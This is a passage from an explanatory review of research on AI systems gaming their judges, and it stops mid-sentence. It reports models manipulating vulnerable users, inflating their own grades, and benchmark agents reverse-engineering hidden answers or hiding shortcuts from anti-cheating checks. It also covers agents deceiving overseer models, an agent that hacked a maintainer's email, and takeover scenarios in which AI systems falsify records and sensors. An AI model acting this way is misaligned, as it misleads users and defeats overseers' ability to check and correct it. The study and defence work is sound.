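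Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are gameable and a model misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 100 conversations contains no bad ones (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity can miss it too. When Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2% gameable users, it scored no differently from the original model on these tests.

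The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

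Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the training had never involved such reasoning. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

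### Did the researchers tell the model whom to target?

The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A critic on LessWrong objected to the claim that the model learned to "identify" vulnerable users, because the researchers had told it who they were.

Micah Carroll replied that telling a model that someone is gullible is different from telling it to manipulate them, and that safety training should, if anything, make the model more careful with such a person. The users were also not gullible in every respect, since the model could win them over only by encouraging the harmful habit, not by telling them a hard truth. But Carroll, who shared first authorship of the paper, conceded that the labels confused the results and were "a poor choice on our part".

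The paper's appendix describes follow-up experiments without the label. In one, the only difference between the profiles was the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles. In another, users gave only subtle hints in their messages. The model had difficulty telling the two groups apart after one message, but not after two.

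In the hardest version, both kinds of user began their conversations identically, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

These experiments answer much of the criticism, but they used equal numbers of gameable and other users. If the model had error rates like those in the hardest version, targeting a small minority would probably not increase its reward. Among 1,000 users of whom 2% are gameable, it would behave harmfully towards 15 gameable users and 196 others, most of whom would presumably rate it badly. So the experiments show that a model can find a small vulnerable group when the signal is clear and a large one when the signal is faint, but not that it can find a small group from a faint signal.

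The critic also pointed to an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models tampered with their reward in only 7 of 36,000 attempts, even after training meant to encourage it. Carroll suspects that those models rarely happened to try the rewarded behaviour. But flattery can earn a slightly better rating at every step, so training can build it up gradually. If this is right, training is more likely to produce influence that can grow gradually than influence that requires one unusual act.

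Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and they consider the simulated feedback plausible only for certain minorities of users. They also tried longer horizons of up to ten steps, which in theory should make influence more rewarding. Harm was not much greater than with one or two steps, but training was unstable, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

The two 2024 studies leave little doubt that training can reward influence over a fallible judge. The size of the effect when judges are well informed is much less certain. Williams and colleagues expect paid evaluators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model that knows nothing about an individual evaluator can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. The critic similarly advised that the main source of feedback should not be the person using the system.

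### Models that set their own grades

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests the extreme case in which a model grades its own work and so does not need to persuade anyone. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) The experiments use two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles. In one version of the training, the model's own grade was its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended only on an external score. In a third, the model did not grade itself, and its reward was the external score.

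When Llama was rewarded according to its own grades for its summaries, those grades rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the external score stayed near 0.05. With external scoring alone, the summaries scored about 0.20. Self-grading thus produced worse summaries as well as higher grades. Mistral also overstated its success, but still got 75% of its sums right.

The gap between the grade and the external score was about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Summaries also showed a gap of about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. Part of the gap for summaries may arise because the external score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score low on that. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is more informative than either figure alone because the two versions differed only in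 whether the grade determined the reward.

This is clear evidence that training rewards influence over a verdict when that influence has no downside for the model. It is weaker evidence about subtler cases, because the model only had to learn to write a high number. The paper also warns that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might still inflate their grades if they realised that people use them to decide whether to deploy the model.

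### Agents that learn from a scorer's feedback

An agent can also learn to exploit its judge during a single task, without further training. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed, gives agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks. Agents can repeatedly submit their work to a hidden scoring program and use its feedback to improve. While developing the benchmark, the researchers looked for cases where agents raised their scores without doing the intended work.

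| Task | What the agent did | Score it obtained | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the flow of a fluid | Worked out the hidden answers from the errors reported over more than 400 submissions | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best submission that modelled the physics |
| Playing the game NetHack | Made its results more variable and submitted 311 times | 1,501 for its best submission | 484 on average |
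| Making a simulated robot walk | Tuned its controller to the one test run that the scorer always used | 301.5 | About 12, averaged over 100 other runs |
| Writing a program-synthesis tool | Put a shortcut in a folder that the anti-cheating checks skipped | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best submission that used the intended method |

In the fluid task, the scorer reported how far off each prediction was. The agent treated these errors as equations, solved them for the hidden answers, and submitted a lookup table. It did not have to break into anything, because the feedback meant to help it improve also revealed the answers. A panel of scientists that comments in detail on every draft could have a similar problem, because after enough drafts an agent may know what the panel checks and what it overlooks.

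The NetHack case is different because no single verdict was false. The agent benefited from being judged by its best attempt, so it had an incentive to play erratically rather than steadily.

These cases are good evidence that current agents can exploit a judge over a long task, but they don't show how often they do. Some came from deliberate stress tests, and the researchers don't report how many runs they searched. All the judges were programs. ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks. It also limited the number of submissions, gave less revealing feedback, and tested agents on several hidden random seeds.

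In their survey, Wang and colleagues predict this kind of progression. They expect models to first exploit superficial features that raters like, such as length and flattery, then shortcuts in reasoning, then the evaluator's own weaknesses, and finally the tools and tests around it. The EdgeBench cases belong mostly to the last two stages. They are consistent with the prediction but are not a test of it, because nobody followed the same models through the earlier stages.

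### Persuasion, deception and coercion between agents

Companies increasingly use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured how well one frontier model could influence another, the overseer, which had to approve or reject its request. Each request gave the overseer grounds for rejection: a plan that raised data-protection problems, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered method. The researchers told the requesting agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

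Telling the agent to deceive the overseer raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average, telling it to persuade raised the rate by 19, and telling it to coerce raised it by 6. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because an agent told to influence the overseer could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision and gave the overseer fewer chances to approve.

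The three methods also overlapped. The researchers had forbidden fabrication in the persuasion runs, but 57% of those runs contained a false claim, against 3.5% of the comparison runs. The 19 points therefore measure the effect of telling a model to persuade, and only partly the effect of honest argument.

The overseers handled threats much better than falsehoods. The agents had tools that let them threaten the overseer with costs or put a named person at risk of harm. When an overseer rejected a request after a threat, it identified the coercion in 80% of cases, and in 77% it stated that the threat had no bearing on its decision. But overseers often accepted false claims. In the code reviews, they also repeated claims about how the software would run that the requesting agent could not have known to be true. An overseer that resists open pressure may still be easy to deceive, especially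 if it cannot check the claims it is given.

Agents could also influence their peers. In another test, two agents did research side by side and shared a forum, and the researchers told one to steer the other in an unproductive direction. This raised the share of runs in which the other agent changed course. The increase was 21 percentage points on average, and more than 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6.

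This is the strongest evidence that models *can* influence judges, at least when the judges are other models, and it draws on more than 52,000 usable transcripts from four of the five test settings. It shows little about whether models would do so without instructions. Willingness also varied, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing in 95% of the runs in which the researchers told it to coerce the overseer. Smith and colleagues say they did not control for whether the models realised they were being tested.

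### Models that people already use

Evidence on released models is easiest to find for sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families, ranging from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to finished products. Base models rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did so at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

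This locates the behaviour in the training that turns a base model into an assistant, but does not prove that the reward caused it. That training usually begins with the model imitating example answers, with no judge scoring it. A model could learn to give way by imitating polite examples. Yao and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of sycophancy with different origins, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover both.

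The best-documented case in a product trained on user approval is still OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, described earlier, although the ratings were probably only part of the cause. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment, but they accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. *Position* takes OpenAI's withdrawals of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare. It also cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' delusions. These reports show harm but cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

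Users notice when ChatGPT flatters them, but they have no way of knowing why it does, so their impressions add little on this point. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online comments about the flattery. Some commenters blame training on human feedback, some suspect a deliberate business decision, and others blame the users.

Some deployed systems have therefore probably learned to please the people who rate them, but nobody outside the companies can say how common or how strong the effect is. A developer could find out by training two versions of the same model, one with user ratings and one without, and having people who can check the facts compare the two versions' answers.

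## Does judging later, with the outcome known, solve the problem?

A user who rates a booking assistant after arriving at the hotel knows whether there is a room. Waiting makes a resolver harder to fool with promises, because they can judge by what happened instead of by what the assistant led them to expect. But if the agent can still act before the judgment, waiting also gives it more time to manipulate the evidence and the people who will judge it.

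### Training with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test the case for delayed judgment in *RLHS*. They argue that the value of advice often depends on what people later do with it. Someone who rates the advice immediately has to predict the consequences, and an AI system can earn a better rating by making the rater too optimistic about them.

In their model, the user talks to the AI, then acts alone and lives with the results. An immediate rating, given after the conversation, reflects the total value the user expects from those results. A rating with hindsight reflects the value estimated by a separate model of the world, which has not seen the conversation. A false promise raises the user's estimate, but it changes the world model's estimate only if it leads the user to a different choice.

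The paper also proves that comparisons between two AI policies become more accurate as the evaluator sees more of the consequences. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward for a single step varies by at most W. The error in the comparison is then at most

γ^(N+1) × W / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and W = 1, this limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees what really happened, and the AI in the model does nothing after the conversation ends.

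Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so the researchers simulated the consequences. A language model played a customer who talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. A world model, also a language model, then worked out whether the product met the customer's needs. The evaluator saw this result as well as the conversation before giving feedback. In training, the evaluator was also a language model, which compared two shops' chatbots and chose the better one.

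In three tasks, the chatbot helped people buy products, choose restaurants and pick online courses. In each, it could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about the features and sometimes the prices. Some features were unspecified, which left room for the chatbot to guess in an option's favour. The user had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the choice failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable option cost $800 scored 0.8.

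With immediate feedback, the chatbots learned to please customers and mislead them. In the shopping task, one model (Llama-2-7B) reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. A model ten times larger simulated those outcomes. When the chatbot's own model did so instead, less accurately, utility was still 0.12. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

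One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and said it had 8K, although the product data didn't list a resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that had 8K.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a similar model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people, half using each version. Participants asked the chatbot about a product, decided whether to buy it, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

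| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, so those ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer the honest one.

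This is good evidence that hindsight protects against false promises, at least in simple cases. The purchases were imaginary, and the study took about five minutes. The simulated evaluator agreed with the majority of human participants in every scenario the researchers checked, but they checked only ten. The larger limitation is that the facts about each product were fixed in a table. The chatbot could lie about a television, but it could not alter it, forge a review or answer customer complaints. The experiment therefore does not test an agent that can influence the evidence about outcomes.

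### What hindsight can miss

An evaluator who sees the true outcome may still not learn what would have happened otherwise. A customer in one of the shopping simulations needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and preferred the cheapest. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so an evaluator who saw only that result had no reason to complain that the customer had overpaid by $180.

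The researchers call this partial hindsight and contrast it with "oracle" hindsight, in which the evaluator sees everything about all the options. Real resolvers seldom have oracle hindsight. For example, a panel can see how an agent's research project ended, but not how the projects the agent rejected would have ended.

Hindsight also corrects people's beliefs, but not the desires the system has given them. Bob, for example, would look back and approve of his conversion to conspiracy theories.

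A simulator avoids the wait and leaves the agent no time to interfere, but the verdict now depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes create no incentive to mislead, because they are independent of what the chatbot says. But the mistakes do depend on which choices the chatbot encourages. If the simulator overrates portable dishwashers, training will favour a chatbot that steers customers towards them.

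Whoever controls the simulator can also bias the training. A shop that ran both the chatbot and the simulator could leave breakdowns and returns out of the simulation. If developers rewarded both the simulator and the chatbot for satisfied customers, the simulator would learn to predict satisfied customers. Simulated hindsight therefore needs a simulator that neither the agent nor anyone with a stake in the verdict can adjust.

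Another way to avoid the wait is to use past events. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training forecasting models on such events while withholding any information from after the forecast date. The resolver then knows an outcome that the model could not have known and cannot change. But this works only for tasks whose outcomes are already known.

### A world that looks good in hindsight

A 2021 story by Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes how judging later might fail. In it, AI systems run factories, investments and defence. People can no longer evaluate the systems' designs and decisions, so they judge them by results.

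The first failures are crude. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue it never earned. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city but disrupt communications so that the city still seems safe.

People respond sensibly, and for some time this works. They penalise fraud when it comes to light, even months later. They correct false accounts and base the reward on the corrected figures. They add satellites and cameras, and they audit the auditors. The AI systems learn that a good quarterly report earns little reward if an investigation will discredit it next year, so they stop faking reports that would be caught this way. So far, the story supports judging later.

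Then the world becomes too complicated for people to check. Machines design and install most of the sensors, and people need other machines to explain the sensor data. People train some systems to look for danger, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, and people cannot tell the true warnings from the false ones. Eventually the machines hack the sensors, seize the data centres and falsify the records so that everything appears to be going well. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

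Each machine in the story searches for plans whose results people will judge good in hindsight. While people can still investigate, the best such plan is usually to do good work. Once the machines can control every later investigation, a plan that leaves people powerless and keeps any sign of wrongdoing out of the records does just as well. A longer review period makes deception harder, but the machines still search for plans whose results will be judged good.

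Christiano did not offer this as a prediction. He assumed a harder technical problem and a worse outcome than he expected, but also a more competent society. He also assumed that the systems would aim at results that look good to people, though he thought it quite possible that training would give them other aims.

A reader asked why no inspection system would earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that people would have to be unable to recognise the plot as harmful even after someone had pointed out every danger in it. If the evidence were comprehensible, people would train systems to explain it. He agreed that this was one of the more pessimistic parts of the story. Extra evidence helps a resolver who can understand it or find a trustworthy adviser who does, and much of the disagreement about late verdicts is about whether the resolver can do either.

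### Editing the record and the score

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, makes a related argument about an imaginary model, Alex, which a company trains on many tasks using human feedback and automatic scores. Cotra assumes that this method produces a model able to do advanced research, that the company keeps making its models as powerful as it can, and that it takes only basic safety measures. Cotra does not claim that all three assumptions are true.

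After the company releases Alex, many copies do research faster than people can follow. The company can no longer judge individual decisions, so it rewards Alex for broad results, such as rising profits or whether people seem better off. The company is judging outcomes, much as supporters of delay would want, but Alex now produces most of the evidence and could show people made-up records of its work.

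Cotra's *Appendices* (2022) discuss tampering during training. If Alex can get into the computer that stores its logs, it can edit them before reviewers read them, for example by correcting wrong predictions once it knows what happened. Delay makes this fraud possible, because nobody knows which prediction will look clever until the event has occurred. Alex could also alter the scores by making a thumbs-down register as a thumbs-up, or by showing raters a fake instruction to press thumbs-up as an attention check. It might also bribe an employee.

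She considers such acts more speculative than subtler ways of exploiting human biases. Opportunities may be rare, and a company that found out later would probably impose a large penalty or retrain the model. Delay makes tampering easier, but it also deters it by leaving more time for someone to discover the fraud.

But the deterrent works only while people can still discover the fraud and change the reward. Penalizing the misconduct that investigators find trains a model to avoid acts that people could punish later. A model can do that by being honest, or by waiting to misbehave until nobody can punish it. Both kinds of model would behave well in training, so the penalties cannot distinguish between them.

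Using a series of ever better-informed judges doesn't remove the incentive to deceive either. Cotra imagines an AI, Alex, answering eight-year-olds while eleven-year-olds grade its honesty, then answering the eleven-year-olds while fourteen-year-olds grade it, and so on. Some group of judges has to be the best-informed available, and Alex can always act as if that group were watching. Similarly, when judging happens later, there is always a last review, and a deception that survives it is still rewarded. But a deception is much harder to maintain for ten years than for a week.

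### Christiano's view in 2026

These arguments date from before AI agents could do much of what they describe, but Christiano now considers the danger close. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people couldn't stop them. He also sees meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (interview with Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

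Part of his concern is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. By Field's account, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task, and the code's maintainer stood in its way. The agent created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. The maintainer was in effect a resolver, and the agent used the time before the decision to try to influence it. This single case from a safety test shows what such an agent can do, but not how often agents do it.

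In another of the lectures, Christiano said that models also adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He added that an AI system resisting a government could create confusion about who was responsible for events. In that case, the facts may never become clear, even if the resolver waits.

Christiano's forecasts also reflect the speed of progress and the poor security of AI companies, so they don't measure how well late verdicts work. According to Patel's summary, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Similarly, better checks in his story work for a time and then fail.

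### How long to wait

The agent in Liang and colleagues' experiments cannot act after the conversation ends, whereas the AI in Christiano's and Cotra's stories can eventually do almost anything. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose an agent hands in a faulty project. Each month there is a 20% chance that the fault appears in the evidence, if it has not done so already. If the agent still has access to the evidence, there is also a 5% chance each month that it gains control of all of it and removes any sign of the fault. The judge looks once, after t months, and catches the fault with probability

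1 − 0.8^t if the agent has no access, and

0.95^t × (1 − 0.8^t) if it has.

As a compromise, somebody could copy the evidence each month to an archive that the agent cannot change. The judge would then catch any fault that appeared before the agent took control.

| Months until the verdict | Agent has no access | Agent has access, but not to the archive | Agent has access to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
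| 1 | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 49% | 44% | 42% |
| 6 | 74% | 64% | 54% |
| 12 | 93% | 76% | 50% |
| 24 | over 99% | 79% | 29% |

If the agent has no access, a longer wait is always better. If it has access to everything, the judge's chance of catching a fault peaks at about 55% after seven or eight months, and after two years it is lower than after three months. The peak comes earlier if the agent is more capable. If the agent's chance of taking control were 20% a month, the best time to judge would be after three months, and the judge would catch only a quarter of the faults. With the archive, waiting longer never makes the verdict worse, but it soon stops helping much.

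Judging later is most useful when the outcome is public, so that many people the agent can't influence record it independently. By then, the agent should also have stopped acting on anything that could affect the verdict. Replacing it with a newer model is not enough if the newer model gains from the same verdict. Someone should store the predictions, logs and criteria at the start, where the agent can't reach them, and add new evidence as it arrives.

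Delaying judgment is likely to do harm when the agent keeps its own records, continues to manage the project or talks regularly to its judges. Even when nobody tampers, luck affects the outcome more as time passes, and an agent that gets one reward after six months learns slowly. Rewarding each step according to where a judge thinks it will lead avoids the wait, but again relies on the judge's foresight.

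The panel judging the agent's six-month research project might wait another year while other laboratories repeat the experiments. Waiting should improve the verdict if the instruments sent their raw data straight to an archive and the agent had no say in which experiments the other laboratories repeated. If the agent spends that year maintaining the database and answering the panel's questions, the panel may judge the project better on the day it ends.

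## Can a forecaster be paid for accuracy without being paid to cause the outcome?

A forecaster scored against a public record has no judge to persuade, but it can still raise its score by changing the outcome. The size of that risk depends on who acts on the forecasts and how the developers calculate the reward.

### Training on real events

Developers now train language models to forecast real events. The model receives information available on a given date and outputs a probability for an event, which the developers store. Once the outcome is known, a program assigns the reward and updates the model.

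*Future-as-Label* avoids the wait by using past events. It trains on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. All the events came after the knowledge cutoff of the forecasting model, Qwen3-32B, so it could not have memorised the answers. For each question, the model produced four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability p. Another language model, with access to later news, decided whether the event had happened. It had no access to the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise but the forecaster could not exploit them. The reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not, and training favoured the lines of reasoning that scored above the average of the four.

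The researchers then tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They measured the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.25. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened.

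| Model | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger, without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Before training, the model was barely better than always predicting 50%. Afterwards it beat the much larger model. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their best version was less accurate than the market's human traders, with a Brier loss of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.151 for the market's prices.

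*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on events that have not happened yet. At eight each evening, the system gives the agent about 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The agent has to search the web at least once before it states a probability. The system stores the whole search and the forecast. At half past eight the next evening, it looks up the outcomes, sets each reward to the negative of the Brier loss, and updates the model. On average, 36% of the questions had no answer available by then, and the system discarded them.

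Three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training. Han and colleagues leave open whether some of the gain came from learning to look up other people's forecasts, since the agents could read prediction markets while they searched.

### Which outcomes could a forecaster affect?

None of these forecasters had a realistic chance to change an outcome during training. Even in *FutureWorld*, where the events had not happened yet, the agent could only search and state a number, which was stored. The experiments were safe because nobody acted on the forecasts; the scoring formula contributed little to their safety. If a company published the same forecasts to a large audience, safety would also depend on the type of question.

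| Question | Who or what decides it | Could a published forecast change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 be 84–85°F? | The weather | No, short of somebody tampering with the thermometer |
| What will a certain type of hog cost per kilogram in China on April 29? | Buyers and sellers | Yes, if enough of them read it |
| Will Trump visit North Korea by April 30? | Two governments | Perhaps slightly |
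| Which of 22 listed words or phrases will Google use on its next earnings call? | A few speakers | Yes, because a speaker who sees the forecast can use or avoid a word |
| Will Trump say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance? | Mostly one speaker | Yes, for the same reason |

The Dallas question comes from the *FutureWorld* training set, the next three from its daily benchmark, and the last from the Polymarket data of Turtel and colleagues. An outcome that the public can verify can still be easy to influence. For example, anyone can count the words in a transcript, but a single person can change how many there are.

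A model trained only on past events may still learn, after release, to exploit questions whose outcomes its forecasts can influence. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways this could happen. The model might compare possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, taking its own influence into account. It might have learned to maximise its score on historical events and keep doing so once it knows that people react to its forecasts. Developers or the market might also favour models whose forecasts happen to move events, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has yet reported a deployed forecaster that does this.

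### Why the accurate forecast can lose

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects its best score from reporting its true belief. The Brier loss and the log score are both proper. But the proof holds only if the forecast does not affect the event, so it does not cover performative prediction, where the forecast does affect the event.

If an event has true probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier loss is

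q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, from 0.25 for a coin toss down to 0 for a certainty. When q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy, so the best report is p = q. When the forecast changes q, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable.

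Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a new charging standard will catch on. Manufacturers are more willing to adopt the standard if it looks likely to succeed, so a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.7p. The only accurate forecast is the one that remains true after publication:

p = 0.2 + 0.7p, which gives p = 2/3.

| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
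|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.002 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that success is certain, although the standard still has a 10% chance of failing. Even a forecast of 0, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, has a lower expected loss than the accurate forecast. Substituting 0.2 + 0.7p for q gives an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.3p − 0.4p². This curve peaks at p = 0.375 and falls towards both ends, so the expected loss is lowest at an extreme forecast.

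With less influence the distortion is milder. If each additional point in the forecast moved the true probability by 0.2 points instead of 0.7, and 2/3 were still the accurate forecast, the best forecast would be 0.72 and the true probability 0.68. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for this case. If the accurate forecast is c and the influence per point is α, with α below one half, the Brier score pushes the forecast away from c by

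α(2c − 1) / (2 − 4α),

up to the limits of 0 and 1. The forecaster exaggerates in whichever direction is already likelier. If publication has the opposite effect, for example because a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks certain, the forecaster gains by understating its confidence.

These cases are typical. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for almost any smooth way in which forecasts influence events, the highest-scoring forecast is inaccurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the error is at most half the influence per point, or 0.35 in the charging example. The actual error there is only 0.10, but that is a poor measure of the harm, because the forecaster has raised the standard's chance of success from 67% to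 90%, choosing the direction that suited its score. If the influence per point were 1, any forecast would come true, so the forecaster would be perfectly accurate while choosing the outcome.

### Can a different formula remove the incentive?

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. What matters is how fast the score falls when the forecast is inaccurate, compared with how fast it rises when the event becomes more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential functions to keep this ratio favourable at every probability. One such rule pays

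e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best forecast then overstates the true probability by the influence per point divided by K. With K = 35, the best forecast for the charging standard is 0.733 and the true probability is 0.713, an error of two percentage points.

But the same small mistake lowers the forecaster's expected reward about 340 times as much when the true probability is near 2/3 as when it is near 1/2. Reducing the error to one point raises that ratio to more than 100,000. A model trained with this rule might learn very little about events with middling probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, so a different formula would not help.

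The exponential solution fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, as in an election with three serious candidates. For any given strength of the forecaster's influence on the outcome, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain margin. This margin shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

A rule that rewards accuracy may also give one accurate forecast a better score than another. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if the forecast alarms them, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the system scores equally well whether the bank is safe or will probably fail.

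Chan considers auditing the forecaster and fining it for misreporting. If the expected fine in the charging example were five times the squared distance between the forecast and 2/3, the best forecast would drop from 1 to 0.69. A flat salary with such a fine would remove the distortion. But to set the fine, the auditor must already have a good idea of the right answer, and Chan does not see how to impose the fine on an algorithm.

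The more practical option is to change the training procedure so that developers observe the outcomes that followed the last round of forecasts, treat them as fixed, and fit the next forecasts to them. For the charging standard, an initial forecast of 0.50 leads to 0.55, then 0.585, and after ten rounds to 0.662, close to the accurate 2/3. The procedure never rewards a forecast for influencing the event. For the bank, forecasts that start above 60% climb to 90%, and those that start below 60% fall to 10%. That could still be disastrous for the bank, but nothing in the training rewards pushing it toward either result. Developers lose this protection if they run many such forecasters and keep the ones with the best scores.

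### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads, because an unread forecast cannot influence anyone. An oracle here is an AI that can only answer questions. After it answers, a random draw decides whether people read the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle gets a reward of zero. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer automatically with a proper scoring rule.

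The oracle's answer affects its reward only when the forecast is hidden, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers, and its best answer is the true probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. This is the same logic as the envelope in which someone *would have* written a reward function, but here the hypothetical case sometimes occurs, so the developers can measure what happens.

Readers then get the probability of success if no forecast appears, which can differ from the probability after they read the forecast. Suppose the charging standard has a 40% chance of success if no forecast appears. The oracle reports 0.40, people read it, and the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.48. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8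 once investors had read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but some error remained when people did.

For a weather forecast this gap is negligible. For a pandemic forecast it could be what the reader needs: how many people will fall ill if nobody is warned. But the design has practical costs:

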